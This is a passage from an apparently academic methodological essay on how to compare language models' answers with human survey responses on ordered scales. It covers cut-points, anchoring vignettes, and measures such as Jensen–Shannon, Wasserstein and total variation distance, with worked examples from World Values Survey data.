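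Given these replies, it is reasonable to trust the order of two groups if it stays the same when the answers are renumbered and only an extreme stretch would reverse it. There is less reason to trust small differences in distance. Bond and Lang themselves accept that researchers could agree on limits to the plausible shapes, for example by assuming that unhappiness varies more than happiness. It is harder to see what limit would suit the importance of friends or the justifiability of divorce.

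Ordered probit can also make much the same assumption as equal spacing. Fabian et al. (2024) show that if reported life satisfaction is normally distributed, and underlying satisfaction is too, as ordered probit assumes, then people use the scale linearly. The two methods can differ more when answers pile up at one end, as they do on the question about violence against other people.

### When groups use different cut-points

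So far, a given attitude has led to the same answer in every group. If cut-points differ, even one group's answers being higher throughout doesn't show that its attitudes are higher. Suppose that two countries have normally distributed attitudes with a standard deviation of 1, and that people in country B need a less positive attitude to choose the higher options:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
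| Mean attitude | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cut-points | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Lowest option | 31% | 21% |
| Middle option | 38% | 37% |
| Highest option | 31% | 42% |

B's average answer is higher under every scoring, but A's attitudes are higher throughout, so concluding that B has the higher attitudes would be an error. Renumbering the answers can't reveal this error, and neither can stretching the attitude scale if the researcher wrongly assumes that A and B have the same cut-points.

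King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, use age to illustrate the problem. If a survey offered only "child", "young adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly", people in a country with a low life expectancy might call themselves elderly at 40. Comparing answers across countries could then rank their average ages in the wrong order. They also quote the economist Amartya Sen on India, where Kerala had both the highest life expectancy and the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor medical facilities, had one of the lowest rates of reported illness.

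A researcher can run a limited test for differing cut-points if a question has at least four options. The researcher sets the first two cut-points to 0 and 1 in every country and checks whether the remaining ones agree. For the happiness question, Bond and Lang firmly rejected a common cut-point for "very happy" across countries. Mexico, which ranked first when happiness was assumed to be normally distributed, had one of the lowest cut-points for that answer, so part of its lead may come from how Mexicans use the words.

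The implied third cut-points for friends, 1.74, 1.89 and 1.78, are much closer together, but they depend on the very few people who chose "not at all important". Matching third cut-points would not prove that the countries use the options alike. If all of a country's cut-points were half a unit higher, the test would still set the first two to 0 and 1, and the shift would appear in the estimated mean instead. If the test rejects equal cut-points, the countries may use the options differently, or the attitudes may not be normally distributed.

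### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues measure differences in cut-points with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Respondents rate themselves and these people on the same options. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so systematic differences in how respondents rate the fictional people should come from how they use the options.

In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The options ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. At one extreme, Alison and her neighbours backed an opposition candidate who had promised to help and was likely to win. At the other, Moses could not vote, believed nobody in the government cared, and suffered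 in silence.

The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. King and colleagues then recoded each person's answer by where it fell among that person's own vignette ratings, such as below Moses, equal to Moses, or between Moses and the next vignette. This reversed the order of the countries. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

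The recoding uses only the order of the ratings, so it assumes neither equal spacing nor a normal distribution. King and colleagues also built a version of ordered probit in which the cut-points vary with characteristics such as country and age. This model requires less data collection than the recoding because only some respondents have to rate the vignettes.

Both methods make two assumptions. Response consistency means that respondents judge the fictional people by the same standard as themselves. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents perceive the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. Bond and Lang doubt the second assumption for happiness, because people want different things from life. They also point out that vignettes can put everyone on one scale without showing that this scale is the right one for calculating means. The same doubts apply to values.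 If a vignette describes a woman who leaves her friends to take a job abroad, respondents in one country may see indifference to friendship, while those in another may see duty to her family.

### Fitting the model to a language model's answers

To estimate both the mean and the standard deviation of a language model's answers, a researcher needs at least two informative cut-points, meaning cut-points with some of the model's answers on each side. The model therefore has to use at least three options. The researcher also has to know where the cut-points are, and usually estimates them from people's answers and assumes that the model shares them.

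If a model always gives the same answer, we can estimate only a range for its attitude. A model that always calls friends "rather important" could have an attitude anywhere between 0 and 1 on the scale used for the three countries, with hardly any spread. The American mean is nearest if the model's position is below about 0.12, and the Chinese mean is nearest if it is higher, so the German mean can't be nearest. If the model always answers "very important", its position could be anywhere below 0.

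Answers split between two neighbouring options are not enough to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation either. Suppose a model chooses "rather important" 70 percent of the time and "not very important" 30 percent. The best-fitting standard deviation shrinks towards zero and the mean moves to the cut-point at 1. A split of 90 to 10 gives the same result. The researcher can use a standard deviation from elsewhere, but the estimated mean then depends on that value. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the two splits give means of 0.87 and 0.68, and with 0.1, they give 0.95 and 0.87.

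The model's probabilities for the options are usually all above zero, which seems to avoid the problem, but they depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. Suppose the four options in the friends question have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. The estimated mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 79, 20, 1.4 and 0.1 percent and lowers the mean to −0.58. This shift is larger than the estimated difference between Germany and the United States, although the model itself has not changed.

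The spread also has a different meaning, because in a country it describes disagreement between people, while repeated replies to one prompt reflect random draws from a single model. A researcher would learn more by varying the wording, the order of the options and, where the benchmark uses them, the profiles of the people the model imitates. The researcher could then estimate how much each source contributes to the spread, much as Howcroft and Rieser separated variation between raters from variation between texts. Pooling questions could also help with a model that gives one answer to most of them, but only if the researcher assumes that the model's spread is similar across questions.

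None of this shows that the model and people share cut-points. Researchers could give both the same vignettes and use King and colleagues' recoding, which works even for a model that always gives the same answer. If the model places itself between two fictional people, researchers can count how many respondents place themselves lower, higher or in the same position. They would need to test response consistency separately, because a model might give guarded answers about its own values but not about those of fictional people.

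## Scores that do not assume equal spacing

A benchmark can avoid assuming equal spacing by using the share of answers each option receives instead of the options' numeric codes. Some of these scores treat the options as unordered categories, while others use their order but not the distances between them.

### Comparing shares option by option

Let p(k) be the share of people who choose option k and q(k) the model's share. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model's shares stand in for people's:

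KL(p, q) = sum of p(k) × log₂[p(k) ÷ q(k)]

The divergence is zero when the model's shares match people's, and it has no upper limit. It is infinite if the model never chooses an option that some people chose. Researchers usually avoid this by giving every option a small minimum share, but the result then depends on the minimum.

The divergence also depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared. In the World Values Survey data that Libovický analysed, the divergence between the United States and Britain is 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other.

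The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both problems. It compares each distribution with m, the average of the two, and the Jensen–Shannon distance is its square root:

distance = √[½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)]

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the same in both directions and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 to 1. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which compared models with 100 people's labels for each example, preferred it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence for these two reasons. Published figures may use different scales, even within one paper. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence with natural logarithms in some tables (maximum 0.69), the same divergence with base-2 logarithms in another (maximum 1), and the distance in others (maximum 0.83).

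The two models compared earlier show how the scores differ. People's shares of the four options are again 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, people to model | 0.50 | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance, equal gaps | 0.10 | 0.067 |

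Model B never chooses the third option, which a fifth of people chose. The Jensen–Shannon distance penalises this heavily and ranks A closer to the human responses, while total variation ranks B closer. Neither measure uses the spacing between options, so dropping the numeric answer codes doesn't settle which model is closer. If B chose the third option 1 percent of the time, its Kullback–Leibler divergence would be about 0.7. If B chose it 0.01 percent of the time, the divergence would be about 2.0.

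### GlobalOpinionQA

GlobalOpinionQA is the best-known early benchmark with a score that ignores the order of the answer options. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The similarity between a model and a country is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer distributions, averaged over the questions.

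Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model in three ways. When they asked the questions as written, its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved towards those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

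The model often strongly favored one answer where people were divided. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. Forty-one percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

An unordered score suits many of these questions. In one, respondents say whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue or dependent on the situation, and these four answers have no natural order. An unordered score can include "don't know", which has no place on a scale of agreement. But the answers to other questions in the dataset run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and the score discards the information in that order. Durmus and colleagues say their method would work with other measures of similarity.

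### Near misses and opposite answers

If everyone in a country answers "very important", a model that always answers "rather important" and one that always answers "not at all important" both have a Jensen–Shannon distance of 1 from the country's answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele reject the measure for agreement scales because it treats all mismatches equally. They are right when the options have a clear order, since "rather important" is closer to "very important" than "not at all important" is under any scoring that keeps that order.

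Ignoring order also has an advantage. When a model always gives the same answer, the Jensen–Shannon distance depends only on how many people chose that answer, so the most common answer scores best. On the earlier five-option question, 35 percent of people chose each end and 10 percent chose the middle. A model that always picks one end scores 0.33 (one minus the distance), while a model that always picks the middle, which scores best under the Wasserstein distance, scores 0.13.

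### When the measures disagree

Libovický's experiment shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models (LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) in English, German and Czech. He compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China, using both the squared difference described earlier and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

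Across all models, prompts, languages and countries, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.465 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.717. Agreement varied a great deal between models, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83 for Mistral but only 0.28 for LLaMA 3.

In one case, the choice of measure changes which decoding method looks better. Libovický prompted LLaMA 3 in English to reply with only a number and compared its answers with Americans'. Sampling the replies, instead of always taking the most probable token, reduced the squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised the divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. In the other seven combinations of model and prompt type in English, sampling lowered the divergence.

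This result doesn't show that uneven spacing caused the disagreement, because the two measures differ in several ways. The squared difference compares averages and uses the answer codes, whereas the divergence compares whole distributions and ignores order. They can disagree under any spacing. Suppose 45, 10 and 45 percent of people choose options 1, 2 and 3, and a model switches from always answering 1 to always answering 2. The model's average moves closer to people's average however the options are spaced, but the divergence from the model to people rises from 1.15 to 3.32 because few people chose option 2. To isolate the effect of spacing, a researcher would have to keep the squared difference and change only the gaps between answer codes.

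*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It scores the same answers with total variation distance and Wasserstein distance, which both compare whole distributions and differ only in the distances they assign to pairs of options. The test used 59 four-option questions from a Pew survey about the economy. Three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, wrote interview answers as members of the public or of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants. Another language model then sorted the answers into Pew's options.

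Three base models and seven populations gave 21 comparisons with a baseline that spreads its answers evenly over the options. The models beat the baseline in 11 comparisons by total variation and in 20 by Wasserstein distance. Dividing the average Wasserstein distance by the average total variation gives the average number of steps a misplaced answer has to move, which was about 2.1 for the baseline and 1.6 to 1.7 for the models. The two measures gave different results because the models misplaced about as many answers as the baseline did, but by fewer steps.

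Qwen3-14B was also closer than Olmo-3-32B to people's answers by total variation (0.263 versus 0.274) but farther from them by Wasserstein distance (0.457 versus 0.443). Total variation ignores the order of the answer options, and the Wasserstein distance used here assumes equal gaps between them, so the comparison doesn't show how uneven gaps would change the scores.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* contains a similar reversal. When three models answered opinion questions in free text, Mistral 7B's answers were closest to people's by Wasserstein distance and Llama 8B's were closest by Jensen–Shannon distance. The reversal may not be due only to Wasserstein distance's use of answer order, because only the Jensen–Shannon distance counted refusals.

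A benchmark can use different measures for different types of question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also uses Wasserstein distance for ordered questions, but Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. The measure can also depend on the purpose of the comparison. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, use the Jensen–Shannon measure to check whether a model's answers shift when the prompt changes, and Wasserstein distance to check how close they are to a country's answers. These choices are sensible, but Wasserstein distance still requires setting the gaps between the answer options.

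### Shares beyond a cut

The simplest score that uses order without distances is the share of answers on one side of a stated cut. The difference between the model and people at the cut after option k is

difference = F_people(k) − F_model(k)

A positive result means the model gives answers above the cut more often. Renumbering the options cannot change the result, which is easy to state in words, for example "Germans call friends 'very important' 12 percentage points more often than Americans do".

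Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, built a benchmark from 35 topics in the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study, including abortion, the death penalty and trust in the press. The benchmark uses a "value polarity score" for each country and topic, which is the share of people whose answer is on the supportive side of the middle of the scale.

The study asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise the ten replies, rather than asking it the survey questions directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each summary as for, against or neither, and these labels gave each tested model a share of support for each topic. The alignment score was the Spearman correlation between the model's shares and a country's across the topics. A model scores well if the topics with the most support in its imagined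 interviews also have the most support in the country.

Rystrøm and colleagues tested three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, without naming a country. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch values. In Danish, three were closer to American than to Danish values, and in Portuguese none showed an American bias. Gemma models that performed better in a language also tended to have higher alignment scores in it. Among the OpenAI models, this pattern was clear only in English.

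None of these results depends on the size of the gaps between answers, but they do depend on where the scale is cut. On a ten-point question about divorce, someone who answers 5 counts as an opponent and someone who answers 6 as a supporter. On a five-point scale, people who choose the neutral option don't count as supporters, whereas the model's neutral summaries seem to drop out of the calculation, so the survey's share and the model's share may not mean the same thing. Using "for" and "against" as labels also assumes that GPT-3.5 Turbo divides opinions at the midpoint of the survey scale.

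A single cut ignores differences between answers on the same side of it. The choice of cut can also determine which country has the higher share, as on the friends question, where the American and Chinese cumulative shares cross. A researcher should therefore choose the cut before looking at the data or publish the difference at every cut.

The rank correlation discards more information. If a model's support for every topic were 20 points higher than a country's, its alignment score would still be a perfect 1. The best scores in the study were only about 0.4, but each was based on fewer than nine prompts per topic, on average, so some of the shortfall from 1 must be due to noise.

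### Medians and pairs of answers

The median option is the lowest option with at least half of the responses at or below it. Researchers can use it to make claims such as "the model's median answer is 'very important' and the median American answer is 'rather important'". They can also count the questions on which the model's median matches a country's, or is above or below it.

Medians are coarse. Americans and the Chinese have the same median on the friends question, but a shift of two percentage points would move the American median to "very important". Describing two medians as "two options apart" only counts options, and the difference in attitude may be large or small.

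Comparing pairs of answers uses more of the data. Take one of the model's answers and one person's answer at random. The probability that the model's is higher is

P(model higher) = sum of q(k) × F_people(k − 1)

where F_people(0) is zero. The probability of a tie is the sum of q(k) × p(k). Statisticians often add half the ties to the first probability to get one number, called the probability of superiority, which is 0.5 when neither side tends to be higher. Rank tests use the same quantity.

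The method also works for comparing two countries. When one Chinese and one American respondent are paired at random, the Chinese respondent rates friends as less important in 35 percent of pairs, the American does in 24 percent, and the two give the same answer in 41 percent. These percentages are the same under every scoring, but which country has the higher average depends on the scoring. The percentages therefore support the claim that the Chinese respondent more often gives the less enthusiastic answer, but not the claim that friends matter less to the Chinese on average.

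This probability measures direction, so it can't serve as an alignment score. A model that always picks the middle of three options gets exactly 0.5 against a country split evenly between the two ends, as if it agreed with people perfectly. The comparisons can also run in a circle. Suppose that the answers of three groups to a ten-point question are spread evenly over these options:

| Group | Options |
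|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 |

In five out of nine pairs each, X's answer is higher than Y's, Y's is higher than Z's, and Z's is higher than X's. No ranking of the three groups is consistent with all these results.

### Rank correlation over countries

A researcher can also check whether a model puts countries in the right order. The model answers a question as someone from each country, and the researcher ranks the countries by the share of answers beyond a cut, once for the model and once for the survey. If d is the difference between a country's two ranks and there are n countries without ties, the Spearman correlation is

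ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

A high rank correlation supports the claim that the model correctly orders countries by, for example, their acceptance of divorce. It doesn't show whether the model exaggerates or shrinks the differences between them. As with the ranks on Hofstede's indices, the correlation avoids the equal-spacing assumption only if the researcher ranks the countries without doing arithmetic on the answer codes.

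Elle's study of reward models, which rate replies during the training of a language model, does not meet this condition. Alignment scores depended mostly on the reward model, but the ranking of population groups was fairly stable, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 between models. The study ranked the groups on the OpinionQA questions using Wasserstein distances that assume equal gaps between answer options. The correlation therefore shows that the groups rank similarly across models under equal spacing, but not that the ranking would be the same under a different spacing.

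Two rankings can also correlate highly even when many positions differ. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) ranked 68 countries by trust in scientists, first with a 12-item scale and then with six of the items. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.971, yet 62 countries changed places, half of them by three places or more, and the largest move was 15 places. Under Spearman's formula, a correlation of 0.971 across 68 countries corresponds to a root-mean-square change of almost five places.

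### Reporting a distance score with its range

A benchmark doesn't have to give up its distance score to be open about spacing. The formula in *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of cultural attitudes in different periods, already contains a separate term for each gap, so anyone with the shares can insert other numbers. Four additions to the published results would be enough:

1. For each question, give the difference between the model's and people's cumulative shares at every cut.
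2. Next to the equal-gap score, give the lowest and highest scores that any spacing could produce.
3. Give the range again for plausible gaps, and state the limit and the evidence for it.
4. For each pair of models or countries, record whether their order holds under every spacing, under all plausible spacings or only under some of them.

The smallest and largest differences give the range over all spacings. If plausible spacings are those in which no gap is more than three times as wide as another, the extreme scores always occur when some gaps have width 3 and the rest have width 1. The lowest score can be found by giving width 3 to the cut with the largest difference, then to the two cuts with the largest differences, and so on, and keeping the lowest result. The highest score can be found the same way, starting with the smallest differences and keeping the highest result. Even a ten-point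 question requires only eight trials in each direction.

As an example, take a model that gives the four options in the friends question probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. Its cumulative shares are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98, which gives these results:

| | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference at the first cut | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.245 |
| Difference at the second cut | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
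| Difference at the third cut | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Score with equal gaps | 0.970 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Range over all spacings | 0.930–0.999 | 0.882–0.995 | 0.755–0.983 |
| Range if no gap is over three times another | 0.954–0.982 | 0.926–0.976 | 0.846–0.950 |

The ranges alone are not enough to compare countries, because each country's lowest and highest scores come from different spacings, and a fair comparison uses the same spacing for both countries. The ranges for the United States and China overlap in both rows, but the American difference is smaller at every cut, so the model is closer to Americans under every spacing.

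The researcher should therefore subtract one country's differences from the other's and apply the same trials to the results. The three pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | Closer with equal gaps | When the order can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | United States | Never |
| Germany and China | Germany | If some gap is more than 4.4 times as wide as another |
| Germany and the United States | Germany | If some gap is more than 1.6 times as wide as another |

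With a limit of three, the benchmark can report that the model is closer to Germany and the United States than to China, but not which of the two it is closer to. With a limit of six, the harsh case suggested by the American ratings of agreement options, the benchmark also could not report whether the model is closer to Germany or to China.

Sampling error needs a separate check. The survey interviewed 2,596 Americans and 3,036 people in China, according to Libovický. At the second cut, the model is 0.012 closer to the Americans than to the Chinese, with a standard error of about 0.008. Another survey could therefore reverse the order at that cut, and "never" would no longer be correct. The overall order would still hold for plausible gaps, because the difference in favor of the Americans at the first cut is ten times as large. Benchmark developers can repeatedly resample the respondents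 and the model's replies and report how often each order holds.

For a benchmark with many questions, the researcher can add up each question's least favourable result, as in the worst-case test described earlier. Whether a pair passes can depend on the assumption that questions with the same options have the same gaps between those options, so it is best to publish the sum with and without that assumption.

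### Unranked pairs, statistical power and single numbers

Scores that use only the order of the options leave many pairs of models unranked, especially on longer scales. If chance alone decided which of two models is closer at each cut, one model would be closer at all three cuts of a four-option question 25 percent of the time, but at all nine cuts of a ten-point question only 0.4 percent of the time. Neighbouring cuts usually agree, so more pairs will be ranked in real data, but requiring a ranking to hold under every spacing will still leave most close pairs unranked.

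That is why the procedure reports plausible gaps as well as the range over all spacings. But it is a poor reason to go back to the equal-gap ranking alone, which orders every pair only by assuming the missing information. In the example, a reader who sees only 0.970 and 0.955 can't know that fairly small differences between the gaps would reverse their order.

Dividing responses at a single cut reduces statistical power. If attitudes are normally distributed, a cut at the median keeps about 64 percent (2/π) of the information about a small difference between two groups' averages. The researcher would need over 50 percent more respondents to detect the difference equally often. Comparing pairs of answers loses only about 5 percent of the information if there are enough options that ties are rare. Testing every cut also increases the probability of finding a difference by chance, so the researcher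 needs a joint test or a stricter significance threshold.

In value benchmarks, the number of survey respondents is seldom the main limit on precision. The standard error of a share near one half is about one percentage point with 2,596 Americans and five points with 100 replies from a model. Libovický found that the squared difference was stable with about 100 replies per question, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores the order of the answers, needed several hundred. Collecting more replies is easy, but it reduces only the chance variation for a given prompt.

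People who publish league tables will also want a single number instead of a range and a list of pairs. For a number that doesn't depend on the spacing, they can use the lowest score that any spacing could produce, which is one minus the largest cumulative difference. In the example, this is 0.930 for Germany, 0.882 for the United States and 0.755 for China. Each figure is a minimum for one country, so Germany's higher minimum doesn't show that it scores above the United States under every spacing. Publishers can show this by giving the two countries a shared place above China.
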